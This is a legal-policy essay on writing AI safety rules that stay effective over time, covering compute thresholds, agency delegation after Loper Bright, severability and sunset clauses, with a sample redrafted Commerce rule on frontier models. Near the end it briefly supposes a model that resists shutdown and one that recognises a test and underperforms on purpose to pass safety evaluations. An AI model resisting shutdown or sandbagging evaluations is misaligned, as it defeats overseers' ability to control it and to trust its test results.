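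In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers a draft federal bill that set its threshold at 10^25. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks, whom President Trump had made his AI adviser in 2025, asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the same draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both criticisms can be right, because a low threshold with light duties covers many firms but restrains few of them. A threshold is therefore hard to judge without considering the duties it triggers.

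Revenue limits correct some of this. Under SB 53 the bus company of 2050 would still be a "frontier developer", but it would escape the heavier duties if its revenue were below $500 million. At 2.5 percent annual inflation, that limit would be worth about $275 million in 2026 money by 2050. The limit also misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, as Safe Superintelligence had in 2025.

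The $100 million cost test that New York abandoned would have aged better in one respect. As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more compute to reach $100 million, so the amount required for the law to apply would have risen without an amendment. But the test would have missed models that reach dangerous abilities cheaply.

Even the word "operation" could become unclear. Developers increasingly train with short, imprecise numbers, which chips process faster. SB 53 counts an operation on a 4-bit number the same as one on a 32-bit number, whereas the export rules for AI chips adjust for the length of the numbers. A judge may also have to decide whether a machine that computes with light or analogue currents performs "integer or floating-point operations". That phrase describes a mechanism, and courts were reluctant to stretch such wording in the cases on autodialers and bump stocks.

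### Ways to keep a definition current

**A fixed number in the statute** carries the least legal risk. Nobody can argue that an agency lacked the power to set it, no new administration can change it alone, and a judge has little to interpret. Its weakness is that it stays the same until the legislature finds time to change it. A court will not update it, as the Supreme Court showed when it refused to update the 1991 robocall law for Facebook's texts.

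California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, and whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

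The department's advice has no legal force, so there is almost nothing to sue over. The risk is that if legislators ignore it, defendants could argue that the legislature knew a whole class of models had escaped the definition and chose to leave them out. The findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), already support that argument. The legislature acknowledged there that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, might come to pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That sentence would make it hard for a judge to read "frontier model" broadly. California's choices will probably matter elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues, because New York has copied the definition but would have to amend its own statute to match any changes.

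**A threshold that an agency sets under statutory criteria** can change faster, and the AI Act gives the Commission this power. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, extendable by another three, and the power runs for five-year periods from August 2024. EU law lets the legislature delegate only "non-essential" elements of an act. A challenger could argue that the scope of the systemic-risk rules is essential, but the argument looks weak for the compute figure, which only creates a presumption.

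In the United States, an agency with the power to update a legal threshold may leave that power unused. In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at which banks must report a cash transaction at $10,000. It could have raised the threshold by regulation at any time, but it was still $10,000 in 2025, when $10,000 in 1972 dollars was worth more than $70,000.

New York's new office may try to use its general rulemaking power to fill this gap, but its authority to do so would be uncertain because the legislature wrote 10^26 into the statute. The state's highest court enforces limits on agency rulemaking. In 2014 it struck down New York City's ban on sugary drinks of more than 16 ounces, holding that the Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to the elected council.

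Laws can leave updates to engineers by referring to outside technical standards. For example, a legislature could define a covered model by whatever test a standards body publishes. Under U.S. federal rules, though, an agency that incorporates a published standard into a regulation adopts a particular edition. Later editions do not apply until the agency adopts them, which protects the public from unannounced changes but can leave the regulation tied to an outdated edition. The CJEU interprets the harmonised standards that support EU laws, so its judges might have to interpret a technical committee's wording as if it were legislation.

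**A capability test** directly addresses what legislators worry about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have federal agencies set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It models these levels on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. That short deadline could create a legal weakness, since courts might strike down levels that bind companies but were issued without notice and comment, as one did with the EPA's monitoring guidance in *Appalachian Power*.

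A developer also can't know a model's capabilities before training it, and test results depend on how hard the tester tries. Two competent laboratories may disagree about whether a model gives a novice real help with a virus. A company penalized on the basis of such a test could argue that it had no fair warning.

What a capability definition covers can also change over time if legislators tie it to the best current models. The AI Act compares a model with "the most advanced" ones. In 2050, a model as capable as the best of 2026 would be far behind, so it would not meet that part of the test, even though it could still help someone make a weapon just as well as when the law was new. The compute presumption might still cover it, if the Commission had not raised the threshold by then. A fixed description, like SB 53's reference to "expert-level assistance" in creating biological weapons, covers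 old dangers more reliably.

### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine the Supreme Court limits how Congress can delegate it. Congress may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935, but several justices have wanted a stricter test.

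They lost the most recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telephone companies pay for the fund, and the FCC sets their contributions with no dollar or percentage cap. The challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. The Court disagreed, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the statute set a real limit by telling the FCC to raise what is "sufficient" for the program, meaning neither too little nor more than enough. In dissent, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, thought the guidance far too vague for a tax.

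The statute in that case defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and requires the FCC to redefine it periodically, taking account of advances in technology. The FCC must consider, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, public health or safety, and whether most households already buy it. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme. An AI bill could treat "frontier model" the same way and direct the agency to consider, for example, whether models of a given kind can help with mass-casualty weapons.

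The more power Congress gives an agency, the more guidance it must provide. The Court has said that Congress need not give an agency any direction on what counts as a "country elevator" for storing grain, but must give substantial guidance on rules that affect the whole economy. A power to revise a threshold is closer to the power to define a country elevator, at least while the threshold covers a dozen companies. The SAFE AI Act draft would grant a much larger power. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim reads this as in effect letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Judges would probably want the statute to state what danger justifies such a limit and when the limit must end.

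*Consumers' Research* also addressed the role of private bodies. The FCC relies on a private company to estimate the fund's needs, and the challengers argued that Congress cannot give government power to private parties. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC decides. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both rely on independent verification organisations, which should be safe if Commerce makes the final decision on their findings. A clause would be much more open to challenge if it let a private auditor block a model without Commerce's approval, or if it automatically adopted each new edition of a standard that a private body publishes.

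### Does Loper Bright stand in the way?

When the Supreme Court heard *Loper Bright* in January 2024, Justice Kagan argued that Congress could not foresee the questions AI would raise and would want people who understood the subject, rather than judges, to answer them. Those who share her worry expect agencies to avoid new rules, or courts to strike them down, now that judges decide what unclear words mean.

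Others expect little to change as long as Congress delegates authority to agencies expressly. The law professor Adrian Vermeule argued soon after the decision that much of the old deference would return under the name of delegation, and agencies' record in cases where judges found a delegation somewhat supports this.

The two camps are mostly talking about different laws, and the pessimists have a strong case about old statutes. In 2024 the Commerce Department based its proposed 10^26 reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for defence purposes. A court would now decide for itself whether that power covers regular reports on software. It would also decide for itself whether the government has the power to make demands that rest on no AI statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers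 until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that want good relations with the government may comply, but one that refused would ask which statute authorised the demand.

When a new statute expressly delegates the definition of a term, the optimists are probably right about that term but too confident about the words around it. Suppose the SAFE AI Act passes with a clause that lets Commerce define "frontier model" by regulation. Courts would review Commerce's threshold deferentially. But the draft would also let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". "Specified" suggests that CAISI chooses the level, while "meaningful" suggests that Congress set a minimum, which a court could interpret for itself.

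In 2045 an agency might accept one engineer watching ten thousand AI researchers, and a competitor or an injured person might sue. The judge would have to decide whether Congress in 2027 thought of that as oversight. Sponsors could avoid much of the argument by adding "as the Secretary determines" after "oversight", but a later Secretary could then determine that almost anything qualifies.

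## How should an AI safety rule be written so that it lasts?

An agency that wants an AI rule to keep its meaning should put every duty in the binding text and write the preamble for a judge who will not defer to it. Official bodies, rule drafters and members of Congress have published drafting advice since *Loper Bright*. Hardly any of it concerns AI, and some of it assumes that agencies should have as little discretion as possible, so a drafter has to choose which advice to follow.

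### Current advice

In Recommendation 2026-6, adopted on June 11, 2026, ACUS advises agencies on writing preambles with judicial review in mind. An agency should name the statute it relies on and explain why the rule fits the statute's best interpretation, based on the statute's wording, structure, purpose and history, and on the practical results of each reading. If the agency believes Congress gave it a choice, it should point to the words that do so and state the limits of that choice. It should also show that its reading matches its earlier guidance, decisions and court filings, or explain why its reading has changed.

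Two further suggestions are especially useful for AI. An agency can explain why its rule would also be justified under a different test, for example by showing that it is justified whether or not compliance costs are counted. If a court later rejects the test the agency used, the rule may survive under the other. Agencies should also admit when they are predicting from incomplete evidence, "without claiming more certainty than is appropriate". Rules for future AI models will usually rest on such predictions.

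The recommendation draws on a report by the law professor Daniel Deacon, whose interviews with nineteen rule drafters suggest that drafters were already doing much of this. Deacon reported on Notice & Comment that the drafters had stopped relying on Chevron deference years before the Supreme Court ended it. They defended the reading they thought best and mentioned deference, if at all, as a fallback. Since *Loper Bright*, some have been less likely to offer policy staff several possible readings and more likely to tell them that the statute won't support what they want. Several also thought it increasingly important to cite a specific delegation instead of a general power to make rules.

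Ryan Mulvey, a lead counsel for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, criticises these findings in a commentary for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. He doubts that nineteen people can represent the whole federal bureaucracy and points out that Deacon's post leaves out the 2025 White House directives on repealing unlawful rules. He also suspects that officials will play down a decision that limits their agency's power. These are good reasons not to generalise about how agencies have reacted, though the interviews are useful evidence of how experienced drafters work.

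The law firm Porter Wright describes a sharper break, contrasting the brief answers agencies gave in 2018 and 2019 to questions about their authority with the long justifications they write now. But two of its examples of the new style, a 266-page proposal on patent fees and a set of tax rules on wages, came out shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which fits the drafters' account better than the firm's.

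Congressional staff have received quite different advice. *The Post-Chevron Working Group Report* (Schmitt, 2025) gives only the views of Eric Schmitt, the Republican who chaired the group of twenty senators, and includes a guide for people who draft bills. Schmitt would ideally leave agencies "nothing more than ministerial duties". He tells staff to define every key term, put numbers and dates in the bill, and search the draft for wording that lets an agency choose, such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "as defined by the Secretary". His model is a Clean Air Act provision on the ovens that bake coal into coke for steelmaking. It allows leaks from at most 8 percent of the doors, 1 percent of the lids and 5 percent of the offtakes (the pipes that carry gas away), and at most 16 seconds of visible emissions each time workers load coal.

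A Congress that followed this advice on frontier models would write a fixed number into the statute, as California did. Schmitt accepts that Congress would have to pass new laws to update the number, because he thinks elected members should make these choices. A drafter who expects the technology to change faster than Congress can legislate will need at least one of the phrases he warns against. Schmitt also recommends rereading the draft as a creative agency lawyer would, looking for uses that nobody intended. The drafter of an AI rule could then reread it as a developer's defence lawyer, and again as an official with orders to get rid of the rule.

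### A clause that would not last

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 to prevent mass casualties from AI. It tells the Secretary of Commerce to require tests of any "frontier model, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation", before a developer deploys it. The department's first draft of the rule is one sentence:

> No developer may deploy a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it passes the evaluations described in agency guidance.

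The reference to guidance is the most serious weakness. Commerce could withdraw its guidance at any time without public comment, and the sentence does not settle whether developers could still deploy models. A safety group could argue that nobody may deploy a model, because no model can pass evaluations that do not exist. A developer could reply that its model has not failed any evaluation and may therefore be deployed. A judge would probably side with the developer, because the safety group's reading would accidentally shut down an industry.

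Even while the guidance existed, a developer could object that the rule let Commerce impose binding requirements without notice and comment, as the EPA did in *Appalachian Power*. The Office of the Federal Register also has a formal procedure for rules that require people to follow material outside the Code, but that procedure ties a rule to one edition of the material, so it would not suit guidance that officials expect to keep rewriting.

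Most of the other words are open to dispute as well.

| Words | What a court might have to decide |
|---|---|
| "developer" | Does this include a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model? |
| "deploy" | Does this cover a company's own use, or a loan to an outside tester? |
| "frontier model" | Is this a separate condition, or only a name for models above the number? |
| "10^26 operations" | Does the count include fine-tuning, or the computing used to generate training data? |
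| "it" | Does the model have to pass, or the developer? |
| "passes" | What result is good enough, and who decides? |

The dispute about "frontier model" could decide how much the rule covers in 2050. Courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant, and "frontier" would be redundant if the rule covered every model above 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore argue that a model must also be among the most advanced of its day. On that reading, Commerce could not act on an older or cheaper model, however dangerous it was. The sentence doesn't mention danger, so a judge would have to look elsewhere for its purpose.

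### The redraft, step by step

Commerce can start by stating the purpose in the binding text, where even a judge who ignores preambles will read it:

> (a) Purpose. The purpose of this section is to stop AI models from causing mass casualties or helping anyone to cause them.

A narrow purpose is more useful than a grand one. If Commerce wrote "to ensure that AI is safe", a later official could cite the paragraph in support of almost any reading. The next step is to define the covered models by what they can do, and to use the number only as a presumption:

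> (b) Definition. A frontier model is an AI model that, with its safeguards switched off and with the tools and computing its users can ordinarily obtain, can:
> (1) give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon that could kill 100 or more people; or
> (2) carry out, without step-by-step human direction, an attack on computer systems that could kill 100 or more people.
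>
> (c) Presumption. The Secretary shall presume that a model is a frontier model if its training, including later training by anyone, took more than 10^26 operations. A developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model passes the tests in paragraph (e) with its safeguards switched off. A model whose training took fewer operations is still a frontier model if it meets paragraph (b).

Under these paragraphs, a firm that trains a very large model to plan railway timetables can get out of the rule without suing, and the rule covers a small model that helps people make nerve gas. The definition doesn't compare a model with its rivals, so it will cover the same abilities in 2050 as in 2027. The phrase about tools and computing accounts for models that perform much better when users let them work longer on a problem.

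Commerce then defines the people and acts that the rule covers, and moves the duty and the test criteria out of guidance:

> (d) Developing and deploying. A developer is anyone who trains or further trains an AI model. To deploy a model is to let anyone outside the developer use it, or to use it inside the developer for any work other than testing it or making it safer. Lending a model to a laboratory for testing is not deployment. (e) Tests. A developer may not deploy a frontier model until an independent laboratory has reported to the Secretary that, with the model's safeguards switched on, (1) people without specialist training who used the model did no better at weapon-making tasks than similar people who had no help from any AI model; and (2) the model failed at every attack on computer systems that the laboratory set it. The Secretary shall choose tasks for each main stage of making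 each kind of weapon and keep them secret.

The weapons test would last longer if it compared people who use the model with people who have no AI help. Ordinary internet access might seem a natural baseline in 2027, but by 2050 an ordinary search may use AI far more capable than anything available in 2027. The comparison group would then do better every year, and dangerous models would pass more easily. The tasks have to stay out of the Code, because a published list would help people who want to make weapons and would let developers train their models to pass. Commerce would also need to specify how many people take part and how large a difference between the groups counts.

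The number will go out of date, so the rule needs a way to change it:

> (f) Review. By January 1, 2031, and every three years after that, the Secretary must publish a review of the figure in paragraph (c). The Secretary may lower the figure, by notice and comment, on finding that a model below it met paragraph (b), and may raise it on finding that most models above it did not. The figure stays in force until a new one takes effect.

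Commerce could amend the number even without this paragraph, but the stated criteria limit the reasons a later Secretary can give. A Secretary who wanted to raise the figure to 10^30 would have to find that most of the models above 10^26 were harmless, or amend paragraph (f) first and explain why. The fixed date is also useful because the APA lets a court order an agency to take a step it has unlawfully failed to take, and a deadline in binding text gives the court something definite to enforce.

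Worked examples come next, in an appendix that Commerce puts through notice and comment with the rule. By convention, an appendix in the Code should illustrate a rule that is complete without it and should not add new duties, so the duties stay in the paragraphs above.

| Example for the appendix | Result |
|---|---|
| A firm uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only plans timetables, and the model passes both tests with its safeguards off | Not a frontier model |
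| A firm uses 10^23 operations to train a small model on a larger one's answers, and it gives novices substantial help with a virus | Frontier model |
| A developer's engineers use a new frontier model to write the company's software for six weeks before the laboratory tests it | The developer has broken the rule |
| A hospital supplier fine-tunes a frontier model that has passed, and its new version passes too | The supplier may deploy it |

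The appendix should state that the examples are part of the rule and that the list is not complete, to avoid the kind of dispute that divided the judges in the Colorado mining case.

### Surviving a partial defeat

If a court finds one part of a rule unlawful, it can void the whole rule, leave the rule in place while the agency repairs it, or remove only the unlawful part. With statutes, judges start from a strong presumption that the valid parts should stand (Caldera 2026). But ACUS's *Severability in Agency Rulemaking* (2018) warns that when an agency hasn't said whether the rest of its rule should survive, courts void the entire rule by default. It also notes that the Supreme Court had never decided how much weight an agency's own view should get.

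When courts strike down part of a rule, they ask whether the agency would have wanted the rest by itself and whether the rest could work, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University. The Fifth Circuit (2026) set a strict standard in a case about a Transportation Department rule on airline fees, saying that judges should generally void the whole rule unless they can say "without any substantial doubt" that the agency would have adopted the rest alone.

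A stock sentence declaring all provisions severable does little to meet that standard. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit declined to follow a severability clause in an FCC rule because the agency had not adequately explained how the remaining part would serve the rule's goals. ACUS recommends that an agency put the clause in the proposed text, invite comment on it, keep it in the final text, and explain in the preamble how each part would operate alone.

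Here the clause has to do more than separate the parts, because a presumption that a model meets a definition is useless once a court has struck out the definition. So Commerce needs a substitute:

> (g) Severability. If a court sets aside paragraph (b), a frontier model is any model above the figure in paragraph (c). If a court sets aside paragraph (c), paragraph (b) applies on its own.

A clause like this can't repair a mistake that affects the whole rule. In the airline case, the department relied on an important study without giving the public another chance to comment, and it conceded that this might have affected the rule's content and scope. If Commerce relies on laboratory results to set its figure, it should publish them for comment with the proposal.

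### The preamble

The preamble has to defend the definition as Commerce's use of a power that Congress delegated, and then as the best reading of the statute in case a court finds no such power. The key passage might read:

> Congress told the Secretary to define "frontier model", and this definition is both a reasonable use of that power and the best reading of the statute. Congress acted to prevent mass casualties, and a cheap model that can help cause them is at the frontier of that danger.

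The last sentence is the weakest part of the argument. In 2027 most people who use the phrase "frontier model" will mean one of the most advanced models available, and a small model trained for a few thousand dollars will not be one. A court might therefore hold that the delegation lets Commerce decide how advanced a model must be but not cover one far behind its rivals. The statute's drafters could have prevented this dispute by choosing a label with no meaning of its own, such as "covered model".

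In the preamble, Commerce should also record which models its laboratories tested in 2027, what help those models gave, how much computing went into them, and why it rejected alternatives such as a test based on revenue. It should say which statements are findings and which are predictions, so that a judge in 2050 can discount a failed prediction without doubting the rest. If critics raise the major questions doctrine, ACUS advises the agency to address the rule's scope and costs and compare the rule with its earlier ones. Commerce has fewer relevant rules to compare, since its past AI rules mostly concern exports.

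### Four possible futures

Judges may stop giving any weight to agencies' interpretations. Schmitt introduced a bill in 2025 that he says would abolish every form of deference to agencies. Under such a law, a judge reading the one-sentence clause would have to interpret "frontier model" and "deploy" by their 2027 usage, and might refuse to enforce evaluations that exist only in guidance. With the redraft, the judge would apply the definitions. Lawyers could still argue about "substantial help", though the purpose paragraph and the examples should narrow the dispute. The greater risk is that a judge who gave no weight even to the express delegation would interpret "frontier" independently and exclude small models from the rule.

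Deference could also come back. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in 2024 to write the *Chevron* test into the APA. If it became law, and courts became equally generous about regulations, they would accept the current Secretary's reading of the one-sentence clause. A Secretary in 2031 could decide that only the single most capable model in the world was at the frontier, and another in 2037 could extend the rule to everything above 10^26 operations. The redraft leaves much less room for either, since courts deferred under *Chevron* only where the text was unclear. It would restrain a Secretary who wanted to strengthen the rule just as much, so if a new danger appeared in 2040, Commerce would have to amend the rule to cover it.

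The two versions differ most under an administration that wants the rule gone. It could disable the one-sentence clause in an afternoon by withdrawing the guidance. To repeal the redraft, it would have to go through notice and comment and explain why the 2027 findings no longer justified the rule. It could try to shorten the process by declaring the rule unlawful, and the preamble's argument about the best reading is meant to counter that claim.

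Such an administration could also weaken the rule less visibly, though, and the redraft does little to prevent this. The Secretary chooses the test tasks in secret, so a Secretary could choose easy ones without anyone outside the department knowing. Commerce could reduce this risk by having experts from another body, such as the national laboratories, certify the tasks and report to Congress. An administration could also ignore violations, which no wording can prevent. Only Congress can let states or injured people enforce the rule in court, because an agency cannot create a right to sue by regulation.

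A capable model may take little computing to train, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The one-sentence clause would not cover such a model. Paragraph (b) of the redraft would, but without the presumption, Commerce would have to prove what the model could do. Commerce might learn of the danger only after the developer had published the model's weights, when a ban on deployment would come too late. The developer might be a firm of a dozen people who never suspected that their model could help make a weapon, and they could fairly argue that nobody had warned them.

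Commerce could require a cheap screening test for every model trained with more than, say, 10^23 operations, or for every model trained on a frontier model's answers. That would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also place a legal duty on thousands of firms whose products are harmless. I see no wording that avoids this tradeoff, so Congress or Commerce has to decide whether it would rather miss some dangerous models or regulate harmless ones.

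The redraft also covers only two dangers, so it would not apply to a model that resists being shut down without threatening anyone's life. The tests are reliable only if a model shows the laboratory everything it can do. A model that can recognise a test and perform badly on purpose could pass while remaining dangerous, and more precise legal wording would not prevent that.

### Is a durable rule desirable?

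Many regulators prefer broad principles, such as a duty to take reasonable care, because details become outdated quickly. The numbers in Schmitt's coke-oven limits are as clear now as when Congress wrote them, but they will matter less as steelmakers stop using coke. A duty of reasonable care would apply to any technology, but what it required would depend on who was enforcing it. The redraft uses a principle for the definition and details for the presumption and the tests, so that the rule still covers dangerous models once the 10^26 figure is obsolete.

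Flexible words do lead to litigation, and developers would certainly fight over "substantial help" and "specialist training", but rigid words lead to it too, as the lawsuit over the 1956 definition of a reactor shows. The right to rebut the presumption gives the owner of a harmless model a cheaper way to contest the rule than a lawsuit.

The objection that this takes more time is harder to answer. The first draft has 22 words and the redraft has about 400, before the appendix, and the preamble would grow by much more. The more an agency proposes, the more objections it has to answer. A recent federal proposal on long-distance drone flights drew more than 44,000 comments. Developers would keep releasing models with no rule in force while Commerce worked, and the next Congress could quickly cancel a rule finished in the last months of a presidency. ACUS accepts that some of its advice may not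 be worth following for routine rules, but a first federal rule on frontier models would not be routine, so Commerce could save little time by skipping that advice.

Commerce could instead work in two stages. In January 2026 ACUS adopted advice on temporary rules, which expire on a set date or after a set event unless the agency acts. It approves of using them to cover a situation while the agency develops a more permanent approach. Commerce could issue a short rule in 2027 with the 10^26 figure and a few published tests, let it run for three years, and use the results to write the longer one. It would need good cause or permission from Congress to skip advance comment. ACUS suggests that when Congress gives an agency emergency powers, it should consider allowing such rules and, if it does, specify how long they may last and how the public can comment afterwards.

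The most serious objection to a lasting rule is that it binds later voters to early mistakes. The procedures that protect a good rule protect a bad one just as well, and people in 2027 will know very little about the AI of 2040. If Commerce's weapons test turned out to block models that design vaccines, patients could wait years for a correction.

Voters can still change the policy by electing an administration that will go through the steps of a repeal. Careful drafting mainly prevents officials from changing what the rule requires without changing its words, which is hard for voters to notice, let alone approve. Clear wording may even help the rule's opponents, since they can show exactly what it forbids. But a repeal can take much of a presidential term and then fail in court, so a rule that most people want gone may survive for years. Agencies also neglect rules that nobody is fighting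 over, as the Treasury did with its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause deals with neglect by making the rule expire. Policies normally continue until somebody ends them, and an expiry date reverses that default, as The Regulatory Review's *Temporary Rules* (2026) points out. ACUS sees value in this when an agency wants to learn from a trial or commit itself to a review, and when conditions are changing fast. AI fits the last case well. An expiry date also gives critics a fixed occasion to present evidence that the rule has failed, and the agency can't keep the rule by doing nothing.

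A sunset would also put the burden on the rule's supporters, because an agency must normally go through notice and comment again to extend a temporary rule. An administration that disliked the rule could end it by waiting, without giving reasons that a court could review. Congress passed a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, and it lapsed in 2004 without a vote to repeal it. Rules can also expire by accident. ACUS warns that agencies lose track of temporary rules or run short of staff, and sometimes leave expired rules in the Code, where people may go on obeying them.

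For these reasons, a sunset makes most sense for the short emergency rule. Commerce would have written it quickly, perhaps without public comment, and its mistakes should not become permanent through inertia. For the longer rule, a compulsory review like the one in paragraph (f) seems better, with the rule staying in force in the meantime. A court could order Commerce to complete an overdue review but could not dictate the conclusion.

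A compromise would let only the 10^26 figure expire. If nobody renewed it, the duty to test would still apply to any model that met the definition in paragraph (b), but Commerce would have to prove that each model met it. This would automatically remove the least reliable part of the rule, but it would also let a hostile administration weaken the rule by not renewing the figure. The choice depends on whether the drafter worries more about an outdated number or an unwilling agency.

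If Commerce does use an expiry date, ACUS advises putting it in the text of the Code, explaining in the preamble why the agency chose that period, and starting the assessment early enough to finish any extension in time. The political calendar also matters, because a rule that expired in the spring of 2029 would need renewal just after an inauguration, when many senior posts are empty. If the rule expired in late 2031, the officials deciding on renewal would have been in office for more than two years.
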